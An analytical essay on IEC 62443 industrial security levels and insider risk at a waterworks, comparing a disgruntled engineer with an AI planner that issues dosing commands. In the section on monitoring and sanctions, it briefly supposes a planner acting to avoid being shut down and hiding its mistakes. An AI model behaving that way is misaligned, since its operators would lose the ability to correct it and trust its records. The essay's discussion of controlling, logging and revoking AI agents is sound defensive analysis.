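The assessors then add the engineer. She already has the account and the screen she would need, so an attempt would almost certainly succeed. If they also think an attempt is likely, they might score the likelihood at 5, which raises the target to SL 4. A score of 5 is extreme, since most engineers never sabotage anything, but even a 4 gives SL 3. A high score is easier to defend for a planner. It sends commands all day, any of which could be wrong without malice, and hardly any owner will have a long enough record to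 show that dangerous errors are rare.

So access raises the likelihood, and the likelihood raises the target. The higher target then lowers the risk only if the requirements that come with it constrain the person or program that caused the increase. For a requirement that doesn't, take SR 1.1, on identifying human users. According to ISAGCA's worksheet, it applies at every level, with these additions:

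- from SL 2, a unique identity for each user
- from SL 3, multifactor authentication (a second proof such as a token) for access over untrusted networks
- at SL 4, multifactor authentication on all networks

The engineer has a unique identity and a token. She satisfies all of these requirements on her way to the dosing screen, so her likelihood stays at 5 and R stays at 20. How much a higher target helps against her depends on the requirements that limit what people can do after they log in.

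The process can catch the problem. At ZCR 5.9, the assessors are supposed to estimate the likelihood again with the countermeasures in place. If they do this separately for the engineer, they will see that the risk has barely fallen, and ZCR 5.11 then requires more countermeasures. However, they may skip this estimate if they follow ISAGCA's guidance that when the capability level equals or exceeds the target level, "then it is presumed that no further action is necessary". That presumption may be reasonable for an outsider, but for someone with valid credentials it skips the step that would have shown that the countermeasures don't work.

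At ZCR 5.12 the assessors can choose measures that aren't in part 3-3. O'Brien's examples include pressure relief valves and pneumatic control loops, which an attacker cannot reach through the network. The waterworks could install a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount of chlorine even at full speed. If that cut the impact from 4 to 2 and the likelihood stayed at 5, the engineer's scenario would score 10 instead of 20. The smaller pump would work equally well against an outsider or a planner of any ability, because its limit doesn't depend on who sends the command.

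### Braband's objections

Braband acknowledges that the draft labelled the matrix and formula as examples, but he thinks IEC meant them at least as a blueprint. He considers the calculation "not only unjustified, but also dangerous", because it lets users avoid thinking qualitatively about security.

Part of his criticism is that the draft multiplies scores for likelihood and impact that are only ordinal, meaning they rank categories without measuring how far apart they are. "Minor" is worse than "trivial", but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. He asks what B times C would mean if the draft had labelled the categories with letters, and why it multiplies the scores instead of adding them.

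Suppose each step on either scale stands for a tenfold increase, so that a "certain" event is ten times as frequent as a "likely" one and a "critical" event causes ten times the loss of a "major" one. The expected loss then depends on the sum of the two scores. A critical but remote scenario (5 and 1) has the same expected loss as a moderate, possible one (3 and 3), yet the formula gives SL 1 to the first and SL 2 to the second. A moderate, unlikely scenario scores 6, above the critical, remote one at 5, although its expected loss is a tenth as large. Braband refers to typical examples, of a kind also found in standards, in which scenarios with the same product of scores differ in actual risk by a factor of almost a thousand.

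He also finds the tolerable score of 4 unjustified and the boundaries odd. A score of 16 leads to SL 3 and a score of 17 to SL 4, though both fall in the highest risk category of the sample matrix. No two whole numbers from 1 to 5 multiply to 17, but the point also holds for 20, the next possible score.

The formula also gives one number, but the rest of the series needs seven, one for each foundational requirement. The draft contained no method for deriving the seven values from that number. Using the same value for all seven would bring back the single grade that the vector was meant to replace.

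Braband's remaining objection matters most for insiders. SL 4 describes a type of attacker in part 3-3 but a risk more than four times the tolerable one in the draft, and IEC did not explain how the two are related. The engineer's scenario reaches SL 4 by the formula, although she needs only her usual screen. An owner who sets SL 4 because of this scenario will find it defined in part 3-3 by a well-funded attacker who doesn't resemble her.

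Braband would keep risk matrices, because assessors use them so widely, and drop only the calculation. He accepts half of one possible argument for the draft, that every risk matrix is crude and that a crude method is easier to use than none.

### Adjusting the vector scenario by scenario

His alternative starts from the seven-entry vector. The assessors assume that the system already meets SL 1 in every entry, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and place each scenario in the matrix on that assumption. They use the matrix only to see which scenarios are acceptable, and they do no multiplication.

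Braband's example has three scenarios. Scenario X has minor impact and is unlikely, so it is acceptable. Y, which has major impact and is unlikely, and Z, which has moderate impact and is likely, are not acceptable. The assessors find that the weakness in Y lies in authentication and user rights, so they raise the first two entries to 2, giving (2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). They then check all three scenarios again, since the change may affect the others. They find that Z is an integrity problem, so they raise the third entry to 2 and, if that isn't enough, to 3, ending with (2, 2, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1). Under the draft's formula, Y would have scored 8 and received SL 1, but in Braband's example SL 1 is assumed to be already in place and is insufficient.

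The assessors can also start from the attacker. In Braband's example, somebody considers level 3 appropriate for four of the requirements, writes (3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 3, 1), and then uses the scenarios to check that choice. The railway groups' guideline is similar. Assessors sort threats by foundational requirement, set an initial level for each threat according to its impact, lower that level where mitigating factors apply, and assemble the vector. They run a risk assessment only after that, to see whether the chosen requirements are enough.

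EUG, EULYNX, RCA and OCORA praise a German railway pre-standard for letting assessors adjust the target level for factors such as how accessible a location is. Lowering the level for a signal box in a locked building is sensible if the threat is a stranger, but not if it is a technician with a key or software already running inside.

Braband's method handles the engineer's scenario clearly better than the formula does, because the assessors have to ask which entry would make it less likely. They check the scenario after every change, so they would notice that raising identification and authentication from 1 to 4 makes it no less likely. Raising use control might help. If no entry moves the scenario into the acceptable part of the matrix, they learn that the vector alone can't solve the problem and that they need something like the smaller pump. The method takes judgment and time, because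 somebody has to decide for every scenario whether a given entry would make a difference, and two teams may well decide differently.

### Levels set by consequence

Some practitioners would rather leave the attacker out. *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)*, a page on the website for PERA, a reference model for factory computing, argues that levels based on the attacker's skills make it hard to compare a cyber risk with the other risks a company pays to prevent. It describes a scale based on consequences, which it says many corporations use, though it names none. SL 1 is a nuisance alarm, SL 2 means slower production or lower quality, SL 3 means a halt in production or damaged equipment, and SL 4 means a risk of death or the destruction of major equipment. A company can estimate the cost of each outcome and compare it with the cost of protection.

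The other argument for this approach is the lack of data on attacks, which also kept probabilities out of the level definitions. O'Brien contrasts control engineers, who work with tolerable accident frequencies around 10^-4, with IT staff, who see hundreds of thousands of attempted intrusions a year. He reports that security experts disagree. Some would set the likelihood at one and rank risks by severity alone, while others prefer cautious estimates based on the skill and access an attack requires.

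Several methods already work from consequences. Idaho National Laboratory's Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering assumes that an attacker who targets a critical system can and will sabotage it. Security PHA Review, which Edward Marszal and Jim McGlone described in a book for ISA, starts from the process hazard analysis, a study of possible accidents that the plant may already have done. For each accident, the reviewers ask whether hacking could cause it and whether any safeguard is beyond a hacker's reach. Where a level is needed, they base it on the severity of the accident, and the zone gets the highest level of any hackable scenario.

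A risk assessment already counts impact, which is one of the two factors in R, and the initial assessment in ZCR 2 is effectively a ranking by consequence. If the assessors fix the likelihood at 5 in the draft's formula, the five impact scores give levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, which is close to PERA's scale. The disagreement is over whether a low likelihood should reduce the target. If it doesn't, an isolated controller whose failure could kill gets the same level as an identical one that anybody can reach from the internet, and the owner spends the same on both. ISAGCA says a detailed assessment must estimate likelihood, and warns that ignoring the uncertainty in that estimate can lead to dangerous decisions.

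The consequence approach is more attractive for insider risk than that reply suggests. Likelihood is an especially poor guide when it depends on whether an employee is angry or how often a new AI model makes a dangerous mistake. An owner who sets levels by consequence doesn't have to guess these likelihoods, and the target stays the same when the model changes unless the planner gains control of more equipment.

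But the controls still come from the lists in part 3-3, so a target of SL 4 set by consequence brings the same token and login that the engineer already has. Setting the target by consequence also gives the label a second meaning. A manager who hears that the dosing zone is "SL 4" may think it can withstand a hostile state, when the level was chosen only because an accident there could kill someone.

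Security PHA Review avoids part of this problem by asking about safeguards before it assigns a level. A reviewer at the waterworks asks whether software could cause an overdose and whether anything physical would stop it. The reviewer can answer both questions without knowing whether the command would come from a hacker, the engineer or the planner.

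## How the asset owner's security program deals with insiders

A smaller pump limits the damage no matter who sends the command, but no plant can physically limit everything an engineer or a planner might do. Where there is no physical limit, the owner has to choose staff carefully, restrict what each of them can do, and notice when something goes wrong. Most of these measures belong to part 2-1, which covers the owner's security program. IEC describes the program's elements as "mostly policy, procedure, practice and personnel related".

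### The 2010 and 2024 editions

In the 2010 edition, IEC described a "cyber security management system" with three categories: analysing risk, addressing it, and monitoring and improving the system. The requirements fill 19 tables, and an annex adds about 100 pages of guidance.

The 2024 edition replaces the three categories with eight security program elements: organisational measures, configuration management, networks, components, data, user access, events and incidents, and system integrity and availability. IEC lists two other major changes. It added a maturity model, and it removed requirements that duplicated an information security management system, the company-wide program that many owners already run for their office IT. The contents list has 87 requirements, and user access has the most, with 23.

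Only buyers can read the wording of the requirements, so the table below matches the two editions by the titles that IEC publishes free.

| Measure | 2010 heading | 2024 requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Personnel security | ORG 1.2 Background checks |
| Signed responsibilities | Personnel security | ORG 1.3 Security roles and responsibilities |
| Training | Staff training and security awareness | ORG 1.4 Security awareness training, ORG 1.5 Security responsibilities training |
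| Separation of duties | Personnel security | USER 2.2 Separation of duties, USER 2.3 Multiple approvals |
| Access review | Account administration, Authorization | USER 1.4 Access rights assignment, USER 1.5 Least privilege |
| Removal of access | Account administration | USER 1.2 User identity removal |
| Monitoring | Incident planning and response | EVENT 1.1 Event detection, EVENT 1.4 to 1.7 on logs and their analysis |
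| Sanctions | Conformance, at most | No title |

None of the 87 titles contains the word "insider". In its introduction to the 2024 edition, IEC describes cybersecurity as protection against "unauthorized access or attack", but the engineer who doubles the chlorine set point has authorised access. IEC also tells owners to address the personnel who surround and use the control system, a group that includes her. The measures that apply to her are spread across three of the eight elements (organisational measures, user access, and events), so an owner who wants an insider program has to assemble it from them.

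The owner also decides which requirements apply. IEC expects the security programs for most older systems to meet only some of them. As in part 3-3, the owner may use compensating measures, such as a locked cabinet around a controller with weak access control.

### Figures on insider incidents

The best-known guidance outside the series is the *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* (2018), from the CERT National Insider Threat Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The guide defines an insider threat as the potential for an individual who has or had authorised access to use that access to harm the organisation, "either maliciously or unintentionally". The definition includes people who have already left.

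The center bases its 21 recommended practices on more than 1,500 cases. The collection began with 150 case files from the US Secret Service, and the center also credits prosecutors, investigators and convicted insiders with providing information. The cases show how insiders who were caught carried out their attacks, but not how often insiders attack, because the collection leaves out undetected cases and organisations where nothing happened. The guide also isn't specific to industry. The center addresses it to eight groups of staff, including human resources, lawyers and software engineers, but not to the people who run a plant.

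ISAGCA's *3 Ways to Reduce Insider Cyberattacks on Industrial Control Systems*, by Michael Pyle of Schneider Electric, cites Verizon's 2019 data breach report for the claim that insiders caused 34% of breaches in 2018, up from 24% in 2016. It also cites a 2018 Ponemon Institute study for an average cost of about $513,000 per insider incident. Both figures are old, and neither is about control systems. Breach counts include a sales clerk's theft of customer records, but they may leave out an operator who deliberately opens the wrong valve without stealing any data.

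His two industrial examples, from a US Department of Homeland Security note, are more useful. In 2011 a lone employee allegedly shut down systems at a US wastewater plant to cause a sewage backup and a methane buildup. Automated safety features prevented the methane buildup, and the authorities caught him. In the other case, a newly fired employee of a natural gas company allegedly broke into one of its monitoring stations and closed a valve, which disrupted service to nearly 3,000 customers.

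A more recent collection, *Cyber security of OT networks*, has the opposite gap. It compiles 69 serious industrial incidents from 2010 to 2025 but excludes insider threats "unrelated to cyber compromise". An engineer who misuses her own screen compromises nothing in the technical sense, so the collection would probably leave her out. Its finding that most documented attacks on control systems begin in the office network is therefore not evidence that insider incidents are rare.

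None of these sources gives the rate of insider incidents per plant per year that an assessor needs at step 5.4 of the risk assessment, so the owner has to choose insider measures based mostly on how each one works.

### Screening, responsibilities and training

ORG 1.2 concerns background checks, and the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), which matches standards against one another, treats it as equivalent to personnel screening. Before the waterworks hires the engineer, it checks her identity and qualifications and perhaps her criminal record. The check works only if her past was recorded and is a fair guide to what she will do later. Hers isn't much of a guide, since her grudge began years after she was hired. The CERT National Insider Threat Center recommends watching for suspicious or disruptive behaviour from hiring onward.

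A planner has no employment record to check, so the obvious substitute is evaluation before deployment. The owner, or somebody the owner trusts, can run the planner against recorded data or a simulator, feed it false sensor readings and misleading instructions, and look for dangerous commands. In one way this is much better than screening a person, because the owner can test a planner in thousands of simulated incidents but cannot do that with an engineer before hiring her.

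But establishing a low error rate takes many tests. If evaluators check 3,000 representative commands and find none dangerous, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A planner that sends one command a minute sends 1,440 a day, so it could still send a dangerous command every day. To show at the same confidence that one occurs less than once in ten years, the evaluators would need to check nearly 16 million commands and find none dangerous. They would also have to assume that the tests resemble the plant and that the planner behaves the same way in both.

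The evaluation also expires when the model changes. An employee's character may change over the years, but replacing a planner's model is roughly like giving an employee's account to a new person. The new model needs its own evaluation for the same reason that a new employee needs a background check.

An employer typically has staff sign a document that sets out what they may and may not do. The signature removes the excuse of ignorance and makes it easier to discipline or prosecute somebody later. This works only if the person understands the document and has something to lose by breaking it. An owner can write the same rules into a planner's instructions, but this configures the software and doesn't obtain a promise from it. People therefore have to remain accountable. The owner can name somebody who answers for the planner, decides when its model or permissions change, and has the authority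 to switch it off.

Training mostly aims to prevent mistakes. Staff who know why they shouldn't plug a found USB stick into an operator station are less likely to do it. The CERT center wants training to cover malicious insiders as well, so that colleagues recognise the signs. ISAGCA's article lists behaviours that staff should learn to flag, including introversion and intolerance of criticism. The list is poor because many good engineers are introverted, and reporting them for it may give them the kind of grievance the plant is trying to detect.

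For an AI model, "training" means the process by which a developer produces it. That process can make dangerous commands less likely, but the asset owner doesn't carry it out and usually can't inspect the result. The part of ORG 1.4 and 1.5 that clearly still applies is the training of the people who work around the planner. Operators need to know which commands the planner may send, what an unusual command looks like, and how to take over by hand.

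### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means that no one can complete a harmful act alone. At the waterworks, one engineer might propose a change to the maximum chlorine dose and another approve it. This works if the two are unlikely to conspire, the second actually checks the change, and the process can wait for approval. The 2024 edition has a separate requirement titled "Multiple approvals".

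This measure transfers to a planner better than most because it doesn't depend on the planner's motives. The planner proposes a command, and a person or another system approves it. The measure does depend on the approver not making the same mistakes as the planner. Suppose a checker misses one dangerous command in 100. Adding a second checker with the same miss rate but unrelated mistakes reduces the misses to one in 10,000. If both checkers are copies of the same AI model, they would probably miss many of the same commands, so the rate might stay close to one in 100. Two copies with separate logins could therefore satisfy a two-approval rule on paper without providing independent checks.

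Human approval has a different weakness, which is that a person can't keep up with the planner. If the planner issues one command a minute, the shift supervisor would have to approve 480 in eight hours and would soon be clicking through them without reading. It is more realistic to let the planner make small adjustments alone and to require approval for rare and consequential commands, such as a change of more than 10% in the chlorine set point. Small changes add up, so the limit has to apply to the total change over a period as well as to each step.

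The owner should also separate the duties around the planner. A technician who can install a new model, widen its permissions and approve its unusual commands can do a lot of harm through it, and the logs will show the planner as the source. The technical requirements of part 3-3 determine how much of this separation the control system can enforce.

### Access review and removal

In an access review, a manager checks the list of accounts to confirm that each person still needs the rights they have. This mainly keeps people from accumulating rights they no longer need. For example, an engineer who has worked in three departments may still have the permissions from all of them. A yearly review is often sufficient for people because their jobs and abilities change slowly.

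The same review can cover software. PLCnext's *Security from the operator's view*, which paraphrases a draft of the 2024 edition, says that "users" under USER 1.1 may be human users, software processes or devices. The draft isn't a reliable guide to the final text. For example, PLCnext describes DATA 1.4 as requiring a secure failure state, but the published DATA 1.4 concerns data retention. But the published titles also include software, since USER 1.6 covers authenticating software services and USER 1.7 covers their rights to log in interactively.

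USER 1.7 may be awkward to apply to a planner. Judging by its title, it concerns whether a program's account can log in the way a person does. Some planners may work through the operator's screen, reading the display and pressing the buttons, because the plant has no other interface for them. The owner then has to decide whether such a planner is a service with unusually broad login rights or a nonhuman user. Treating it as a service is more cautious, because the owner then has to justify the login.

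Least privilege can be stricter for a planner than for the engineer. Managers tend to leave people some extra rights for emergencies and trust them not to use those rights otherwise, but the planner needs only the set points it controls. Its access review also can't wait for the annual date if the owner installs a new model every few months, since the same rights may let the new model do more. CM 1.4, the 2024 edition's change control requirement, is the natural trigger for that review, provided that the owner treats a new model as a change that requires one.

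When somebody leaves, the owner closes their account. In PLCnext's paraphrase of USER 1.2, the operator removes unneeded accounts immediately and works closely with human resources, who know who is leaving and when. But the fired gas worker allegedly broke into a building and turned a valve, which closing his account would not have prevented. Closing an account also doesn't take away what a former employee knows about the plant.

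A planner can't turn a valve by hand or enter the building, so closing its account removes more of its power than closing the engineer's does, but only if the owner finds every route the planner can use. It may have several credentials, a stored copy of a key, or another program that passes on its commands. Human resources won't report that a planner is leaving, so the owner has to define the events that should lead to closing its account, such as the end of a supplier's contract, a replaced model, or a test that somebody forgot to shut down.

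USER 1.3, "User identity persistence", seems to have the opposite effect. In PLCnext's paraphrase, accounts needed for essential operations must not expire automatically, because losing them could endanger health, safety or the environment. The operator has to work out which operations are essential, which software they need and which accounts that software uses. If the waterworks comes to rely on the planner for essential dosing, the planner's account would be one of these, and disabling it would itself be hazardous. So an owner who wants to be able to revoke the planner's access has to keep the plant able to run without the planner, and has to practise running it that way.

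### Monitoring and sanctions

The 2024 edition has nine requirements on events and incidents, including ones on detection, logging, log access and log analysis. The CERT National Insider Threat Center also recommends establishing a baseline of normal behaviour for networks and employees, which the requirements' titles don't mention. With a baseline, an engineer who logs in at three in the morning and downloads the controller programs stands out. Monitoring can prevent harm only if there is some warning beforehand and somebody reads the records in time.

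Both can fail at a plant. *Cyber security of OT networks* reports that programmable logic controllers often keep minimal logs, so an attacker can issue critical commands without leaving an audit trail. Better-equipped plants copy the network traffic and analyse it instead. Even with good records, the engineer can double the set point in a minute, and an analyst who reads the logs days later will only find out after the fact.

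Logging a planner is easier in principle than logging a person, since the owner can record every command with the inputs and model version behind it. A baseline of normal behavior is less useful. The planner works every night, so activity at odd hours is not a warning sign, and a new model may change its behavior all at once for harmless reasons. A sequence of commands may also do damage even though each one looks normal. An automatic check on the physical process, such as a chlorine sensor that stops the dosing, acts faster than a person reading logs and doesn't require knowing what is normal for the planner. The planner should also be unable to alter its own records, which would fall under EVENT 1.6, on access to logs.

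Pyle argues that for insiders the owner should put deterrence before detection, because detection may come long after the attack. Deterrence works only if the engineer believes that the act would be traced to her and that she would lose her job or go to prison for it. A compensating measure can make the act harder to trace. In IEC's example of a control room, guards and gates admit a known group of staff where the system can't identify each person. The guards keep strangers out, but if six operators share one account, the records won't show which of them doubled the chlorine. Tracing the act is even harder if the planner sends its commands through the same account.

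The 2024 titles don't mention sanctions. IEC was removing duplication with the company's general security management system, so it may have left discipline to that system, or it may cover discipline under responsibilities. Labour law and criminal law apply to the engineer whether or not part 2-1 mentions them.

An AI planner has no job to lose in any sense that would restrain it, and shutting it down afterwards removes its access rather than punishing it. A developer can make dangerous commands rarer by penalising them during training, but this changes what the planner tends to do before anyone installs it, whereas deterrence works on somebody who is tempted and holds back. If a planner did act to avoid being shut down, the owner would have more to worry about, because the planner could serve that purpose by hiding mistakes as well as by not making them. Penalties can still apply to the people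 around the planner, for example through a contract that makes the supplier pay for damage.

So Pyle's order doesn't apply here. Because the owner can't rely on deterrence, it has to do more to prevent harmful commands and to stop them quickly.

The CERT center's last practice, positive incentives, has no counterpart either. Its guide reports a survey in which insider misbehaviour was less common where employees felt the organisation supported them. The correlation doesn't prove that support prevents sabotage, since unhappy employees may both misbehave and report less support. Supporting employees is still plausible advice in the case of the engineer who lost a promotion, and probably cheaper than most of the technical measures. Two other practices, on handling conflicts at work and reducing stress, address causes that a planner doesn't have, since it doesn't get tired or resentful. That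 is an advantage over night-shift staff, but it also leaves the owner with fewer warning signs.

### Maturity levels and security levels

All of these measures fail if people don't carry them out. A rule that somebody closes accounts on the day of departure protects nothing if it takes the office four months. The maturity scale in the 2024 edition grades this. IEC defines the levels in part 2-2, its 2025 guidance on running a plant's protection, roughly as follows:

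- ML 1: staff carry out the process ad hoc, often without documentation.
- ML 2: written procedures or training programs exist, but there may be a long delay before anyone follows them.
- ML 3: staff practise the documented process on the control system, and the owner can show that they repeat it over time.
- ML 4: the owner also measures the process and can demonstrate that it is effective or improving.

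Since a security level measures only technical strength, the two grades can differ widely. The waterworks might install equipment capable of SL 3 throughout the dosing zone but leave former employees' accounts open for months, or it might have excellent procedures but use controllers that can't distinguish between users.

Part 2-2 combines the grades in a security protection rating, a value from 0 to 4 for each technical requirement. The assessor first checks whether the technical, physical and organisational measures together can fulfil the requirement. If so, the requirement gets the security level that part 3-3 assigns to it. The assessor then checks whether staff carry out the organisational measures repeatably. At ML 3 or ML 4, the rating equals the security level. IEC leaves the rating undefined below ML 3.

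A requirement assigned to SL 3 may depend on prompt removal of old accounts. If the waterworks has a written procedure for this but can't show that anyone follows it, the process is at ML 2 and the requirement gets no rating, however good the equipment is. After a year of records showing that staff closed every account on time, the process reaches ML 3 and the rating becomes 3. The owner uses three versions of the rating: the target, the rating designers predict before operation, and the rating the plant achieves at a given time while running.

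An undefined rating is harsh for a plant that does most things right, and IEC accepts that ML 1 and ML 2 give some protection. For internal use, an owner may replace the undefined ratings with its own values, as long as the rating never falls when maturity rises.

The scheme is useful for insider risk because it makes the human part of a control visible. IEC says that human behaviour can significantly increase a system's attack surface, and gives the example of a careless insider, an authorised user who doesn't keep her password confidential. But the malicious engineer can keep her password secret, attend every training session and follow the procedures until the day she doubles the set point, and her conduct up to then supports a rating of 3.

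The rating also depends more on whether organisational measures are repeated than on whether they work. IEC treats their effectiveness as a prerequisite and doesn't assess it in this scheme, so a manager who approves every account on the list each year without reading it still leaves a good record of repetition. ML 4 requires evidence about effectiveness or performance, but gives the same rating as ML 3. Because the scheme rates the technical requirements of part 3-3, a measure such as a background check counts only if a technical requirement depends on it.

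IEC's maturity level definitions don't address how to rate a process when the planner's model is replaced. Maturity is about how reliably the personnel in charge carry out procedures, judged partly on their past performance. Suppose the waterworks has the planner's model review the access logs. It will do so every night without fail, which looks like ML 3 almost at once, but that record applies only to the version that produced it. After an upgrade, the logs may show a hundred nights of reviews by the old version and none by the new one. A cautious assessor would put the process back to ML 2 until the new version has its own record. With a new model every three months, the process might seldom leave ML 2.

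Part 2-2 is also provisional. IEC issued it as a Publicly Available Specification, a type of document that it withdraws automatically after four years. IEC says it expects later editions of the series to include the concepts. An owner can use the ratings now to find procedures that exist only on paper, but a rating of 3 does not measure how well the plant resists attacks by its own staff.

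## Which requirements still work against someone who holds valid credentials

A waterworks can follow every procedure for years, and its controllers may still carry out an engineer's command to double the chlorine dose. Whether they do depends on the technical requirements in part 3-3, many of which don't restrict her once she has logged in. Multifactor authentication is the clearest example, because she has the token.

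IEC groups the requirements by foundational requirement. Grouping them instead by their effect on an attacker gives a rough measure of how much each security level helps against someone who is already inside.

### What each level adds

IEC maps requirements to levels in Table B.1 of Annex B (from page 75 of the 2013 edition), which is available only to buyers. The same mapping appears under each requirement, and free paraphrases of those passages are good enough for a count, with a few exceptions. The paraphrases disagree about the levels for passwords and certificates (SR 1.7 to 1.9), so the count below omits these three requirements, which all concern logging in and would only add to the first column. For input validation and the protection of system clocks, the level comes from the matching component requirement in CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), the draft amendment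 to part 4-2.

That leaves 94 entries, made up of 48 requirements and 46 enhancements.

| | Keeping strangers out | Limiting authenticated users | Recording and detecting | Keeping the plant running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | 17 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 37 |
| Added at SL 2 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Added at SL 3 | 14 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 28 |
| Added at SL 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| All levels | 45 | 13 | 21 | 15 | 94 |

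The fourth column holds entries that do none of the other three jobs, such as backups, emergency power and tests of the security functions. The sorting is a matter of judgment, and several entries could go in more than one column:

- Unique identification of users counts as recording. A shared password also keeps strangers out, and what a unique identity adds is mainly a record of who did what.
- Session locks and the automatic end of idle remote sessions count as keeping strangers out, because they protect a session that its user has left open.
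- Firewalls and network segmentation count as keeping strangers out, although they also hinder an insider who wants to reach another zone.
- Input validation, application partitioning and the removal of unneeded functions count as limits on authenticated users, because they apply to everybody.

Another reader might classify a few entries differently, but the main result would hardly change. Going from SL 1 to SL 4 adds 57 entries. About half of them (28) keep outsiders out, 16 record or detect, and only 6 limit what an authenticated user can do. Two of those six are a cap on simultaneous sessions and a ban on flooding other systems with traffic, and neither would hinder the engineer. The other four are all enhancements of a single requirement, SR 2.1, and one of them relaxes a limit. An owner who pays for SL 4 in all seven entries of the vector is mostly buying protection against outsiders.

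The requirements that matter most for an insider begin at different levels, and three of them never become stricter.

| Requirement | First applies | Added at higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| SR 1.2 Identification of software processes and devices | SL 2 | SL 3: a unique identity for each |
| SR 2.1 Authorization enforcement | SL 1 | SL 2: covers software and devices, roles can be redefined; SL 3: supervisor override; SL 4: dual approval |
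| SR 2.12 Non-repudiation | SL 3, for human users | SL 4: software and devices too |
| SR 3.5 Input validation | SL 1 | Nothing |
| SR 5.4 Application partitioning | SL 1 | Nothing |
| SR 6.2 Continuous monitoring | SL 2 | Nothing |

### Identity and permission

The engineer and the planner can both send the same command to set the chlorine dose to twice its normal value. The engineer can send it from her screen out of spite, and the planner can send it because a sensor is faulty or because its new model handles low flow badly. Both have permission to change this set point, and the controller accepts any value from zero to five times the normal dose.

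Authentication does not block the planner's command at any level, because the planner's identity is genuine. The controller must authenticate the engineer at every level, but it must authenticate software only from SL 2, where SR 1.2 begins. In an SL 1 zone, the planner may therefore not need the credentials the owner issued. At SL 2 the controller authenticates the planner, though the planner may share a key with other programs. From SL 3 the planner needs its own identity.

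The controller then checks permissions under SR 2.1 by comparing the sender's role with a list of allowed actions. It finds that both senders may write to this set point and goes ahead. The check works as IEC intended, but permissions typically determine who may change a value, and the harm here comes from how far the sender changes it.

Use control concerns users who have already logged in, so its levels ought to describe the engineer better than those of the other foundational requirements. In CENELEC's draft, SL 1 reduces the risk of "casual or coincidental misuse", and SL 2 to SL 4 reduce the risk of "circumvention" by increasingly capable attackers. SL 1 doesn't cover the engineer's act because it is deliberate, and the higher levels don't cover it because she circumvents nothing. Read literally, the four descriptions leave out deliberate misuse of a permission the user legitimately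 holds. The draft covers only components, so applying this reading to whole systems would require comparing it with clause 6.1 of part 3-3.

An owner could still write a limit into the permission itself. CENELEC notes that privileges may vary with the time of day, the user's location and the means of access, and lists rule-based policies among the options. A rule that lets the planner change the dose by at most 10% would fit. But this passage of the draft doesn't mention limits on values, and a component can pass without supporting them.

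The first enhancement of the component requirement, which begins at SL 2, extends permission checks to "all users", including software, but its pass criterion refers only to each "identified and authenticated human user". An evaluator who followed the criterion literally could approve a controller that never checks the planner's permissions. The draft is out for comment, so CENELEC may well correct this drafting slip.

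### Least privilege

Least privilege means that each user gets only the rights the job requires. IEC placed it in clause 4.4 of part 3-3, among the constraints that apply to the whole control system, outside the seven foundational requirements and their levels. CENELEC proposes to delete the matching constraint for components in part 4-2. Components would then have to support least privilege only from SL 2, under an enhancement to authorization enforcement, so a component could be certified at SL 1 without supporting it.

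Least privilege helps a lot against people who have more rights than they need. It helps much less against the engineer, because setting the dose is her job. If the owner took that right away from her, somebody else would have to hold it, and that person would pose the same problem.

Least privilege is a limited safeguard against a planner, because a planner is useful only if it controls something that matters. This is true even if it has no rights beyond its own set points. The more of the plant the owner hands over to it, the more harm it can do using only the rights it needs.

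### The argument for SL 2

ISASecure's *The Case for ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2 as a Minimum* (2024) makes the strongest case that the lower levels already help against insiders. ISASecure is a certification program founded by ISA, and the institute behind it represents asset owners, suppliers and certification bodies. ISASecure has an interest in selling certificates, but the paper's argument rests on specific requirements and is easy to check.

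At SL 1, a component can meet the login requirement with one shared account per role. The supplier may also fix each role's permissions so that the owner can't change them, and the component doesn't have to check what software is allowed to do. SL 2 removes all three weaknesses. ISASecure lists the ability to tailor roles to the site, "limiting unnecessary insider access", among the main reasons to choose SL 2.

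Few other requirements in the catalogue do as much against insiders as letting the owner define roles. Suppose 30 people at the waterworks have accounts on the dosing controller, but only 4 need to change the dose. If the supplier has built in a single "technician" role that includes set points, all 30 can double the chlorine. If the owner can define a role without set points and assign it to the other 26, only 4 can. If all 30 were equally likely to try, this would cut the risk of sabotage by this route by about 87%. It would also prevent a maintenance contractor who opens the wrong menu from changing the dose by accident.

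The calculation slightly overstates the measure's benefit, because the four who remain probably know best how to do damage. It also assumes that the owner uses narrow roles. A component certified to SL 2 lets the owner define them, but a hurried integrator may still give everyone a broad role.

ISASecure says only that SL 2 makes components more resilient against "authorized users who may try to perform actions they are not authorized to perform". The 26 fit that description, and the controller now refuses and logs their attempts. The engineer is one of the four, so SL 2 changes almost nothing for her except that her name appears in the record.

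By the institute's own figures, few of the requirements added at SL 2 concern insiders. Part 4-2 has 50 requirements at SL 1, 93 at SL 2, 116 at SL 3 and 122 at SL 4, though these totals count some requirements separately for each type of device. The step to SL 2 adds 43, more than the other two steps together. By ISASecure's tally, 11 of the 43 check that software is authentic, 6 protect against physical access, and only 2 limit what a logged-in user may do. Both of those are enhancements of authorization enforcement. ISASecure didn't examine when an owner should go beyond SL 2, so its paper doesn't cover what would stop the engineer.

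SL 2 matters more for a planner than for a person, because below it the controller may have no permissions to enforce. ISASecure warns that software and devices below SL 2 escape authorization enforcement, since a system can't check the rights of something it hasn't identified. The entries in an SL vector therefore depend on one another. If an owner chooses 4 for use control but 1 for identification, the controllers must restrict software whose identity they aren't required to verify.

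It is less certain whether the owner can also give the planner a tailored role. ISASecure refers to a note that extends permission mapping to software and devices, but CENELEC's draft requires it only for human users. If the draft takes effect unchanged, a certified controller might still allow staff roles to be redefined but treat every program alike.

### Valid values and separate partitions

After identifying the sender and checking its permission, the controller examines the command itself. SR 3.5 requires input validation. CENELEC says one aim of the component version is to prevent data from being misinterpreted. Its examples include text that a program runs as instructions and a misplaced decimal point. The usual checks cover syntax, length and out-of-range field values.

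Input validation is quite good at catching accidents that produce absurd values and poor at catching harmful values that look ordinary. The controller's dose field allows at most five times the normal dose, so it rejects the tenfold dose caused by a slipped decimal point but accepts a doubled dose.

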